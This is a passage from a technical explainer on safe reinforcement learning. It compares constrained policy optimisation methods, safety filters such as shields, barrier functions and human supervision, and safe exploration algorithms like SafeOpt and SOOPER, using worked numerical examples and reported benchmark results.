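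At each update, SB-TRPO requires only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. It does this by blending the best step for reward with the best step for cost. For example, if β is 0.75 and the reward step would raise the cost by 1 while the cost step would lower it by 2, the blend has to lower the cost by 1.5. That takes one sixth of the reward step and five sixths of the cost step. With β = 1, the idealised rule is the same as CPO's.

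In tasks with finitely many states and actions, an exact version of the rule converges to the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, to the highest reward at that cost. For neural networks, Wagner and colleagues prove only that a small enough step lowers the cost and, if the two aims don't conflict, does not lower the reward.

The experiments compared SB-TRPO at β = 0.75 with ten older methods, all with a cost limit of zero, over five training runs of 20 million steps per task. The table shows two of the seven tasks. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms that keep each update small. The versions used here add a Lagrangian penalty.

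| Method | Car Circle: reward | Car Circle: mean cost | Car Circle: episodes without violation | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: mean cost | Point Goal: episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 22 | 86% | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 18 | 81% | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

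SB-TRPO offers the best compromise in these two tasks, though not everywhere. In Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot has to stay below a speed limit, CPO scored slightly higher than SB-TRPO (880 against 860) and had no violations. In Point Goal, almost a third of SB-TRPO's episodes still included a violation. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

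Loosening the cost limit did not help the older methods much. When Wagner and colleagues raised it to 15, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly, but safety clearly declined.

### Choosing a method

For training in a simulator with a budget above zero, a Lagrangian method is a sensible first choice. It needs little new code and has the best safety record of the group in *GUARD*. A proportional term is worth trying if the cost oscillates. CPO is an alternative for simple robots, or when the Lagrangian method fails to learn the task. For a zero budget in a simulator, SB-TRPO has the strongest results of these methods.

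On a real system, where violations during training do harm, the designer needs to start with a safe policy. A barrier method can then improve that policy gradually, but it requires more data and yields a lower reward. Li and colleagues' algorithm suits only tasks with few enough states to list.

None of these methods checks individual actions, so they are not enough on their own if a single violation is unacceptable. A policy that meets the limit in training may still exceed it later, as Kwon, Lamp and Feng found when they tested diabetes policies on unseen patients.

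### Reading the training curves

A developer can spot the common failures by plotting reward, cost and λ over time, with the budget as a horizontal line. Plotting each run separately is best, because averaging runs can cancel out their oscillations. The rewards of a policy trained without a limit and a policy that does nothing are also useful reference lines.

When λ oscillates, cost and λ both rise and fall in waves, and λ peaks about a quarter of a cycle after cost does. The final cost may look fine even so, so Stooke and colleagues also add up the excess over the limit across all policies in the run. For the three policies in the worked example, the total is 35 + 15 + 0 = 50.

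In a reward collapse, the reward and the cost fall together and the reward stays low, usually while λ is high. Recovery can be slow. With d = 25 and η = 0.05, λ falls by at most 1.25 per update, so it needs at least 800 updates to fall from 1,000 to zero. CPO has no running λ to plot, but a long series of recovery steps is a similar warning sign.

A policy that does nothing has a flat cost curve close to zero, so it is easy to mistake for a success. The sign of the problem is a reward curve that settles near the reward for doing nothing. If the budget is above zero, a cost far below it is another sign that the policy is giving up reward it could earn within the limit. Wagner and colleagues expose both idle and reckless policies with a score that averages reward over all episodes, counting every episode that contains a violation as zero.

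The average cost can also hide very bad episodes. *Saute RL* reports the costs of a simulated car during training under CPO and two Lagrangian methods. The average costs per episode were between 14 and 17, but the 99th percentiles were between 64 and 83. Plotting the 99th percentile next to the average makes such episodes visible.

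## Blocking unsafe actions during learning

Training under a cost limit makes unsafe actions rarer, but it does not stop any particular one. A safety filter does this by checking each action before it takes effect. It sits between the network and the system that the network controls, and at every step it

1. receives the current state and the action that the network proposes;
2. works out whether that action could take the system out of the safe set;
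3. passes the action on if it is safe, and otherwise sends a safe action in its place.

The network learns from what happens next, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A filter can run during training, after deployment, or both, but it protects the system only while it is running.

### A car approaching a wall

The car can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. It is 12 metres from a wall and moving at 10 m/s. The filter checks an action every 0.1 seconds, and a barely trained network requests an acceleration of 3 m/s² every time. In the first step, the car moves 1.015 metres and its speed rises to 10.3 m/s.

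| Step | Action checked | Distance left afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 10.985 m | 10.609 m | Passes |
| 2 | Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 9.94 m | 11.236 m | Blocked |
| 2 | Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.98 m | 9.604 m | Sent instead |

The filter intervenes when the car is 11 metres from the wall, because another 0.1 seconds of acceleration would make a crash unavoidable. Full braking is the simplest replacement, but braking at 3.15 m/s² would also keep the car in the safe set. Some filters switch to a fixed fallback policy, such as full braking, and others select the safe action closest to the one requested.

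A short formula gives the safe set for this car. Most systems have no such formula, and filters differ mainly in how they detect unsafe actions without one.

### A person as the filter

People can often see danger coming even when nobody can model the system, which is why test drivers sit in self-driving cars. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of human supervision on three Atari video games, with one outcome in each game chosen to count as a catastrophe. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the network was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the network received a penalty.

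The program recorded every decision, and the researchers used these records to train a classifier to imitate the person. The classifier then took over the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, at full speed. The researchers set its threshold to avoid missing catastrophic actions, even if that meant blocking some harmless ones.

No catastrophes occurred in Pong, where the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where the player had to avoid shooting its own barriers. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, deaths fell about 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The classifier was unreliable in situations that looked different from its training examples.

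Penalties without blocking did not work as well, because the networks kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after a network had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues therefore never switch the classifier off.

The main obstacle is labour. The time a person must spend is roughly

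time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. After some training, the network attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days, so training a classifier takes the least time while the network still attempts catastrophes often. The method also requires that a person can avert the danger at the last moment and that the system is slow enough for human reactions.

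More recent work is meant to relieve the person sooner. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene in a robot's training, what to do and when to hand back control. A person can still take over if needed.

### Shields

If engineers can describe the system roughly, they can calculate the unsafe actions in advance. A shield is a filter built from a finite model of the system and a logical rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate it with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A network controls the inlet valve and learns to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. In temporal logic, half of the valve rule is

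G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G means "at every second" and each X means "one second later", so a valve that closes has to stay closed for two more seconds.

The model gives only ranges for the flow, with 1 to 2 litres per second entering when the valve is open and 0 to 1 leaving. A program combines the model and the rule into a game with 602 states, in which the flows always take the worst values the model allows. The program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which the controller cannot guarantee avoiding a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the safe set, and the shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in that set.

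The resulting shield does not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it could lose up to 3 litres. The program computed the shield in less than a second. The shield needs no information about energy use, which the network handles.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield never lets the system break the rule, and that it blocks an action only if some system that fits the model could then break the rule. Both results depend on the model. If a pipe bursts and 3 litres per second flow out, the real tank no longer fits the model and the guarantee no longer holds.

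A shield can give the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or correct the network's choice afterwards. If it corrects the choice, the designer has to decide whether the network receives a penalty for the blocked action or the reward that the replacement earned. Neither option ensures that the trained policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Penalties can also distort the task. In one grid world with a moving obstacle, the only version that found the best route used no penalties. The network ranked three actions, and the shield took the highest-ranked safe one.

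In a simulated driving task, the shielded network never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. But someone has to write a finite model that covers everything the system might do. Researchers are working on shields that use probabilities and learn the model from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

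### Filters for continuous motion

Robots and vehicles move through a continuous range of positions and speeds, so engineers usually define the filters directly on those quantities. Three designs are common.

**Control barrier functions.** A control barrier function h gives every state a number, which is at least zero inside a safe region and negative outside it. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

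dh/dt ≥ −α h(s)

Here dh/dt is how fast h changes under the action, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far inside the region, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. At each step, the filter finds the permitted action closest to the proposal:

minimise ½‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h(s)

In many mechanical systems, dh/dt depends linearly on the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve within a control step.

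For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus v²/10, and the condition becomes a ≤ 5(αh/v − 1). At 12 metres and 10 m/s, h is 2. With α = 1 the car must brake at 4 m/s², whereas with α = 10 the request to accelerate at 3 m/s² still passes. At this speed, the filter starts to reduce that request 26 metres from the wall with α = 1, and 11.6 metres from it with α = 10. A larger α therefore makes the corrections later and sharper. Finding h is the hard part. If h doesn't account for the limits of the brakes, the filter may call for a deceleration that the car cannot produce.

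**Predictive filters** test an action by simulating it, followed by a fallback policy, until the system reaches a state known to be safe. In the simulation of the car's first step, the car accelerates for 0.1 seconds, then brakes fully and stops 38 centimetres from the wall, so the filter allows the action. This method needs a model and a fallback policy, but no formula for the safe set. The simulation must also be long enough. The car needs 2.06 seconds of braking to stop, so a filter that simulated only 2 seconds would end with the car still moving and reject a safe action.

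**Reachability-based filters.** These calculate the largest possible safe set in advance. Let g(s) be the distance from failure in state s, with negative values for states in the failure set. The calculation finds the value V that satisfies

V(s) = min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) )

where s′ is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best to avoid failure. At 10 m/s, it is 2 metres for a car 12 metres from the wall, and −1 for a car 9 metres away. The safe set contains the states with V of at least zero.

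Researchers usually solve this equation on a grid, which quickly becomes too large as the number of quantities grows. With 100 points for each quantity, six quantities need a trillion grid points. According to Oh and colleagues, the limit is about six continuous dimensions. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate V, but the approximation can be wrong.

### Why a perfect filter need not lower performance

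Engineers have often assumed that a filter makes a policy safer at the expense of the task. Oh and colleagues prove that this is not inevitable. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which has two properties in every state of the safe set:

- Whatever the network proposes, the action that takes effect keeps the system in the safe set.
- If the proposed action would already do so, the filter leaves it unchanged.

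The theorem gives three results for a perfect filter, such as the stopping-distance check for the car. The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm proven to converge on ordinary tasks also converges on the filtered one. A policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered task is also within ε of the best safe policy's reward, as long as the same filter stays in use.

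The proof of the last result compares the equations for the best achievable value, V*. If φ(s, a) is the action that the filter sends when the network proposes a, then

max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V*(s′) ] = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V*(s′) ]

The two sides are equal because the filter turns every proposed action into a safe one and keeps every safe action available. Choosing freely through the filter is therefore the same as choosing among the safe actions. Both tasks have the same equation, which has only one solution.

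Besides the perfect filter, the theorem assumes that

- every training episode starts in the safe set;
- the system, the rewards and the filter do not change over time;
- rewards are bounded;
- the learning algorithm still explores enough, and meets its other usual conditions, when the filter is on.

The theorem makes its comparison with the best safe policy, so an unsafe policy could still earn more reward. It also covers only the final result of learning, not how quickly learning reaches it.

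Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a walled square. The car has 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, so the researchers could not compute a perfect filter. They trained a fallback policy and an approximate V instead, and built two filters from them:

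- The value-based filter trusted the learned V. It let some violations through, though fewer than either method without a filter.
- The rollout-based filter simulated each proposal, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and approved it only if the car came almost to a stop. It had no violations in either task, over five training runs.

The rollout-based filter was reliable because a stationary car is safe, and the simulation checks that the car can stop. If the learned fallback policy is poor, the simulated car fails to stop and the filter rejects the proposed action. Errors in the fallback policy therefore make the filter more cautious without making it less safe. However, the filter needs accurate predictions, which are much easier to get in a simulated benchmark than on a road.

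Both filters ran during training and in use. The final rewards matched or exceeded those of CPO and of a standard algorithm that only ended the episode at each violation. In the circling task, the rollout-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the car wasted less time on crashes. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps in one task and 150,000 in the other. Training the filter's networks took another 2 million simulated steps, although one filter can serve many tasks. Safe training on a real car would therefore still depend on a good simulator.

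### What filters cost in practice

Results on more complicated robots are mixed. *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated three robots that carry a load together through gates and corridors, with a barrier-function filter running both in training and in use. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added a filter to a finished policy for a real robot hand, so the filter ran only in use. The hand had to turn and move a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife or a wineglass into 4,800 target positions without dropping it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a filter alongside the policy of a simulated humanoid that had to stay out of a protected area, such as the space around a person, and kept the filter on in use.

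| Study and task | Filter active | Safety: without → with filter | Performance: without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: carrying a load, ordinary training | Training and use | 127.5 → 1.9 collision steps per 1,000 | 67.3% → 59.3% success |
| The same task, full SAGE training | Training and use | 127.5 → 0.5 collision steps per 1,000 | 67.3% → 71.0% success |
| Chuang and colleagues: hand with motion capture | Use only | 16 → 4 drops in 1,200 goals | 95.2% → 91.5% of goals reached |
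| Chuang and colleagues: hand with depth camera | Use only | 88 → 46 drops in 1,200 goals | 71.8% → 66.7% of goals reached |
| Zhang and colleagues: humanoid walking | Training and use | 80.4% → 99.95% of runs safe | 2,428 → 2,365 reward |
| Zhang and colleagues: humanoid after a push | Training and use | 21.5% → 85.5% of runs safe | 123 → 80 reward |

The robots in the first row trained with the filter on and still did worse, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a perfect filter. Their filter predicted the motion only one step ahead, using a model that could be wrong, which also explains the remaining collisions.

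Li and colleagues identify another problem, this time in the training signal. Suppose the car's filter always picks the closest safe action. In the second step, it turns requests for 3 m/s² and 4 m/s² into the same braking at 3.15 m/s², so the training signal does not favour the smaller request. SAGE restores part of this signal by using a softer correction in the training calculation, while the exact filter still determines the robots' actions. On its own, this change cut the share of proposals that broke a safety constraint from 24.2 to 12.4 per cent. SAGE also coordinates the updates of the three robots' policies.

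The gain over the unfiltered robots is small, since success rates varied by about 3 to 4 percentage points between evaluation runs. In one narrow gate, success stayed 10 points lower than without a filter. Filtering also raised the rate at which robots dropped the load, which collision rates don't measure, from 16.0 to 37.4 per cent. SAGE brought it down only to 20.8 per cent.

The filter also made the hand miss more goals, but it missed fewer for each prevented drop when the policy failed more often. With motion capture, the filter prevented 12 drops but the hand missed 44 more goals, or almost four for each drop prevented. With the less reliable depth camera, it prevented 42 drops and the hand missed 62 more goals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the hand is holding. The benefit also varied by object. With the depth camera, drops of the wineglass fell only from 51 to 40 in 300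 goals.

This filter doesn't sort actions into safe and unsafe. It is a network that adds a small correction to every action, and in training it earned the following reward at each step until the object fell:

1 / (1 + w × mean squared correction)

The operator can change w at any time. The filter corrects freely when w is zero, and higher values keep it closer to the original policy. The tests in the table used 0.5. In simulation with the rubber duck, this filter halved the drop rate, from 9.1 to 4.5 per cent, and lowered success by less than one percentage point. A learned reachability filter with a similar drop rate lowered success by ten points. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a filter that has to predict each drop is at a disadvantage because objects often slipped from stable-looking grasps after barely visible finger movements.

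### When the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions

A filter can hide how little the network has learned. If the car's network keeps outputting 3 m/s² and the filter overrides unsafe commands with full braking, the car brakes for 1.7 seconds until it is 70 centimetres from the wall and moving at 1.8 m/s. The filter then allows one burst of acceleration and brakes again, so the car jerks towards the wall without ever hitting it.

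This is most likely when the filter is added only after a policy has been trained. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied a simulated game in which two four-legged robots race to opposite ends of a field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Adding a learned filter to policies trained without one raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. The policies kept proposing unsafe moves, and the constant corrections disrupted their play. A policy trained with the same filter won 76.5 per cent of its games, compared with 56.0 per cent for the best of the others.

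In a version of the game with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training cut the win rate of the strongest policy trained without it from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent, and made the policy no safer. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated driving task, where reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the policy did not train through the filter. The robot hand's performance fell much less, probably because its filter had trained on the finished policy's actions.

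A network trained with the filter may still be unsafe without it. The theorem covers only the actions that take effect, so even an optimal policy may rely on the filter to correct it. In Pong, the network trained with the filter still attempted a catastrophe in about 1 per cent of episodes.

### Overcautious filters

A filter that blocks safe actions violates the second condition of the theorem, because the best safe policy may need one of those actions. During training, it also prevents the network from learning what reward those actions would have produced. A filter may block safe actions because the model is too conservative, the simulation ends too soon or α is set low.

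Zhang and colleagues tested two values of α on the walking humanoid, using a barrier function for a simplified model of its motion. With α at 0, 99.95 per cent of runs were safe and the reward was 2,094. With α at 5, the reward rose to 2,373, but only 94.8 per cent of runs were safe. Their learned filter matched the 99.95 per cent safety rate with a reward of 2,365, which means that the simplified model, not the task, caused much of the caution.

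A filter can also prevent a robot from completing its task. When the robot arm swung about while the hand was spinning the lightbulb in a difficult position, the filter kept the bulb in the hand but stopped it from turning in 3 of 10 trials. In another test, the hand had to pick up a rubber duck lying on its side and set it upright. It succeeded 7 times out of 10 without the filter and 3 times out of 10 with it. Chuang and colleagues could not tell exactly why, but neither the policy nor the filter had been trained to pick things up.

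### Learned filters without proof

The filters that scale to complex robots are mostly neural networks, and a high safety rate in tests is not a guarantee. The policy that Wu and colleagues trained with their filter still violated a safety rule in 10 per cent of games. Zhang and colleagues state that their controller has no formal guarantee of safety, and give three reasons:

- The network that predicts harm discounts the future, so it can underrate a danger that is many steps away.
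- The filter is trained with a finite penalty for predicted harm, so it may accept a little harm to stay closer to the proposed action.
- Both networks make errors.

The size of the penalty matters a great deal. In the simplest test, where an object has to stay between two limits on a line, halving the penalty made almost no difference. Cutting it to a quarter of its original size reduced the share of safe runs from 100 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

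A filter that learns alongside the policy also gives little protection early in training. This one initially passes on nearly every action unchanged and becomes stricter as the penalty rises. The program also stores unsafe events for the filter to learn from. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many violations occurred during training, and the method as it stands should be used only in a simulator.

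Learned filters have an advantage when no safe action is left. An exact filter then has no solution to its optimisation problem, and the designer has to provide a separate response. The humanoid's learned filter instead moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. After a hard push, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the protected area. In runs where every method entered that area, the robot with the learned filter intruded about 40 per cent less deeply on average than the robot without a filter, though only slightly less than the best of the simplified barrier filters.

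## Exploring outward from behaviour known to be safe

A filter can block dangerous actions only if it can predict which ones are dangerous, and for many systems nobody has a good enough model at the start. The learner then has to find out what is safe by trying actions, some of which could do harm. Safe exploration methods limit this risk by starting from behaviour that engineers already know to be safe and moving outward in small steps. This relies on similar actions having similar effects, so that a good result from one action is also evidence about untried actions close to it.

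### One setting at a time

SafeOpt, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), applies this idea to a device with a list of possible settings. Each setting has an unknown score, and the device must never run at a setting that scores below a threshold h. In one of the paper's applications, the device is an implant that stimulates the spinal cord of injured patients, and its settings must not cause pain. The algorithm needs a seed of at least one safe setting and a number L, the most the score can change per unit of distance between settings.

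SafeOpt models the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting a predicted score and an error band. The band is narrow near settings that the device has tried and wide far from them. Its lower end is the pessimistic value and its upper end the optimistic value. SafeOpt allows a new setting x′ if some setting x that it already allows satisfies

pessimistic value at x − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

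Suppose a patient's comfort score must be at least 5 and changes by at most 2 points per milliamp (mA), and the seed is 2 mA. After several trials at 2 mA, the model predicts a score of 8 ± 0.5.

| Setting | Pessimistic value after trials at 2 mA | Allowed? | Pessimistic value after trials at 3 mA | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mA | 7.5 | Yes | 7.5 | Yes |
| 3 mA | 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 | Yes | 7.2 | Yes |
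| 4 mA | 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 | No | 7.2 − 2 = 5.2 | Yes |

More trials at 2 mA could not establish that 4 mA is safe, because even the optimistic value of 8.5 would give 4 mA only 4.5. Trials at 3 mA can, since in the table they produce a prediction of 7.6 ± 0.4, which is enough for 4 mA to pass.

SafeOpt chooses each trial from two groups of allowed settings. One contains the settings that could still be the best. The other contains those, like 3 mA, where a good result could allow a new setting. SafeOpt picks the setting with the widest error band across both groups.

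Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial scores at least h, and that after enough trials SafeOpt finds a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The number of trials in the proof grows with the size of the reachable set, and halving ε at least quadruples it. The proof assumes that the seed is safe, that L is correct, that the measurement noise has a known limit, and that a known number B bounds how irregular the score function is.

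*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses the same algorithm to tune the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft, starting from one safe set of controller parameters. This works when there are few parameters. Three parameters with 10 possible values each give 1,000 settings to keep track of, while a network with 1,000 such parameters would give 10 to the power of 1,000.

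### Systems that keep moving

In SafeOpt, one trial does not affect the next. A moving system, like the car approaching the wall, also has to avoid states from which it cannot recover. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines a state as safe if the current policy can return the system from there to a chosen target state, such as a car driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane.

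To check this, the method uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good choice. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most c, the system never leaves that region and eventually settles at the target.

Engineers supply v, a rough model of the system, and a policy that is safe close to the target. A Gaussian process estimates the errors in the rough model, which gives an error band for the value of v after any action. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

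1. Improve the policy using the current model.
2. Find the largest c for which the policy lowers v throughout the region, even at the pessimistic end of the band.
3. List the actions whose pessimistic outcome is still inside the region.
4. Try the action on the list with the widest band, and update the model with the result.

An exploratory action may raise v as long as the system stays inside the region. If c is 10 and v is 8, the algorithm may try an action that leads to 9 ± 0.5, since the policy can recover from 9.5, but not one that leads to 9 ± 2, since v could reach 11.

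Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no trial takes the system out of the region from which it can recover. They also prove that the method eventually explores at least as much as a learner that starts with estimates, accurate to within ε, of how every safe action changes v. For this second result, they assume that the system can reach any state in the region to run a trial there, which they acknowledge is often untrue in practice.

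The researchers tested a simplified version of the method on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to keep upright. The starting policy came from a model with too little mass and no friction, and it was safe only for small tilts. After 50 measurements, a network with two layers of 32 neurons was safe over a much larger region, and the pendulum never fell during learning. To learn faster, the researchers fixed the error band at two standard deviations. The prediction is then likely to be right in each state individually, but the theorem holds only if it is right in all states at once. The program also checks the region on a grid of states, so the method becomes too slow as the number of dimensions grows.

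### SOOPER: exploring with a fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that needs no grid and works with neural networks. It starts with a fallback policy that is safe but may be slow or clumsy. While a new policy explores, SOOPER keeps checking whether the fallback could still finish the episode within the cost budget d.

To make this check, it trains several neural networks to predict the system's next state, and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Before each action, it forecasts the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback for the rest of the episode:

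forecast = expected sum of (predicted cost + λ × uncertainty)

The factor λ sets how pessimistic the forecast is. The new policy stays in control as long as

cost so far + forecast < d

Suppose, ignoring discounting for simplicity, that the limit d is 10 and the episode has already accumulated a cost of 4. If the forecast is 5, the total is 9 and learning continues, but if the forecast is 7, the total is 11 and the fallback takes over. The safety proof requires the fallback to stay in control until the episode ends.

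The forecast can fall as the model improves. If the forecast of 7 is 3 for predicted cost plus 4 for uncertainty, and more data reduce the uncertainty to 1, the forecast drops to 4. The same action then passes, so the range of permitted behaviour grows without anyone changing the rule.

Between episodes, SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model, where unsafe actions harm nobody. A simulated episode ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from that point. If that estimate is 20 and another safe course of action would earn 30, training favours the other course. The policy also earns a bonus for entering states where the model's predictions are uncertain, which leads it to collect data there. Since this training task has no separate cost limit, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm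 can solve it.

### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is within the budget in every episode of learning. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- Random disturbances to the system are independent and follow a normal distribution.
- The designer knows how quickly the system's behaviour, the reward and the cost can change between similar states and actions, and has a bound on how irregular the system's behaviour is.
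- The model is calibrated, which means that the real system lies inside the model's error bands everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The fallback meets the budget on every system that is consistent with the designer's initial knowledge.

The guarantee covers the expected cost, so single episodes can still go over budget. When an action passes the check with a total of 9, that figure is an average over what might happen next. With bad luck, the car could end up in a state where the fallback's forecast is 8 instead of 5. The fallback would take over at once, but the episode would probably cost about 12. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees for particular states as future work, along with learning in systems that cannot reset after each episode.

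A second theorem bounds the total reward lost during learning, compared with following the best safe policy in every episode. Over N episodes, this total shortfall grows at most in proportion to Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the system. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. If Γ stayed constant, running 100 times as many episodes would cut the bound on the average shortfall to a tenth.

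### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

The main simulated experiment covered five tasks from standard benchmarks for robot control and navigation and from a model race car. In each task, the researchers trained the fallback on one version of the system and then continued learning on another with different dynamics. The race car's fallback, for example, came from a model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five tasks, and its final reward matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit. The comparison included SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy, and two common algorithms for learning under a cost limit.

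These results are averages over 128 runs of each policy, and they concern undiscounted cost, while the theorem limits discounted cost.

They then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback came from a simulator. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the car's final reward was about twice the fallback's, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. The cost of a collision increased with the car's speed, so the car could touch a tyre gently and still meet the limit.

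In other experiments, when simulated episodes no longer ended at the point where the fallback would take over, the policy did not learn to avoid that point, and costs stayed high in two tasks. A good fallback also speeds up learning. In one navigation task, the researchers halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. A policy that started as a copy of the fallback learned the task, but policies that started from scratch did not learn it within 200 episodes, even with a safe backup.

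### Exploring before optimising

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, explores first and pursues the reward later. In the first stage, it ignores the reward. From the policies that meet the safety budget under every plausible model of the system, it runs the one expected to pass through the most uncertain states. In the second stage, it maximises the reward under the same safety condition.

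As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe is safe in every episode and ends close to the best policy it can safely reach. The first stage, exploration, can be very long in theory, because doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound on the number of episodes by at least 64. In practice, 10 episodes of exploration were enough on two small simulated systems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no safety cost during those episodes, while a version that relied on the model's average prediction did, but ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

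For robots that learned from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks. A network with random starting values cannot yet predict danger, so the first 200,000 steps, less than 5 per cent of all the data, were a warm-up with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit far less than the methods it was compared with, though one of them earned slightly more reward. In three tasks where the robot earned nothing until it reached the goal, ActSafe also did much better than a version that pursued only the reward and so had little incentive to explore.

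SOOPER avoids a separate exploration stage, in which performance can be arbitrarily poor. This helps when every episode matters, as it would for a patient. If only the final policy matters, exploring first does little harm. But SOOPER needs an exploration bonus of the right size. In one of Wendl and colleagues' tests, a small bonus led to too little exploration and a large one to too much, and both lowered the total reward.

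Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise both methods for being too cautious and for using bonuses that need careful tuning. Their alternative randomly samples several plausible models and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. It has no exploration bonus. The policy maximises the reward unless its episodes would provide too little information, in which case it has to explore more.

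The safety proof requires enough random models for at least one to be close to the real system. If each model has a 1 in 100 chance of being close, about 300 models give a 95 per cent chance that at least one is. Each model's chance shrinks exponentially as the number of quantities in the state grows. If it is 1 in 100 with one quantity, it is 1 in 10,000 with two, and the learner needs about 30,000 models. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

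### Learning only from safe behaviour

A more cautious option is not to explore beyond safe behaviour. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026), a behaviour policy collects all the data, and the method assumes that this policy stays in the safe set. The policy does not have to perform well, but it has to vary its actions so that the learner can compare them.

Like the dosing methods that learn from treatment records, the learner estimates the long-run reward of each action (its Q-value) and may overestimate actions that are missing from the data. Standard Q-learning values a state by the highest of these estimates. Lim and colleagues instead weight each estimate by how often the behaviour policy takes the action:

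value of next state = λ ln Σ π_b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here π_b(a) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a, slightly smoothed so that no action has zero probability. The factor λ (unrelated to SOOPER's) controls how strongly the result depends on the behaviour policy. Suppose a familiar action has a Q-value of 5 and a probability of 0.99, and an untried one has an overestimated Q-value of 8 and a probability of 0.01. Standard Q-learning would value the state at 8, while this formula with λ = 1 gives 5.17.

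The finished policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π_b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), so in this example it would take the untried action about 17 per cent of the time. With λ = 3 this falls to about 3 per cent, but the policy then has less freedom to improve on the behaviour policy.

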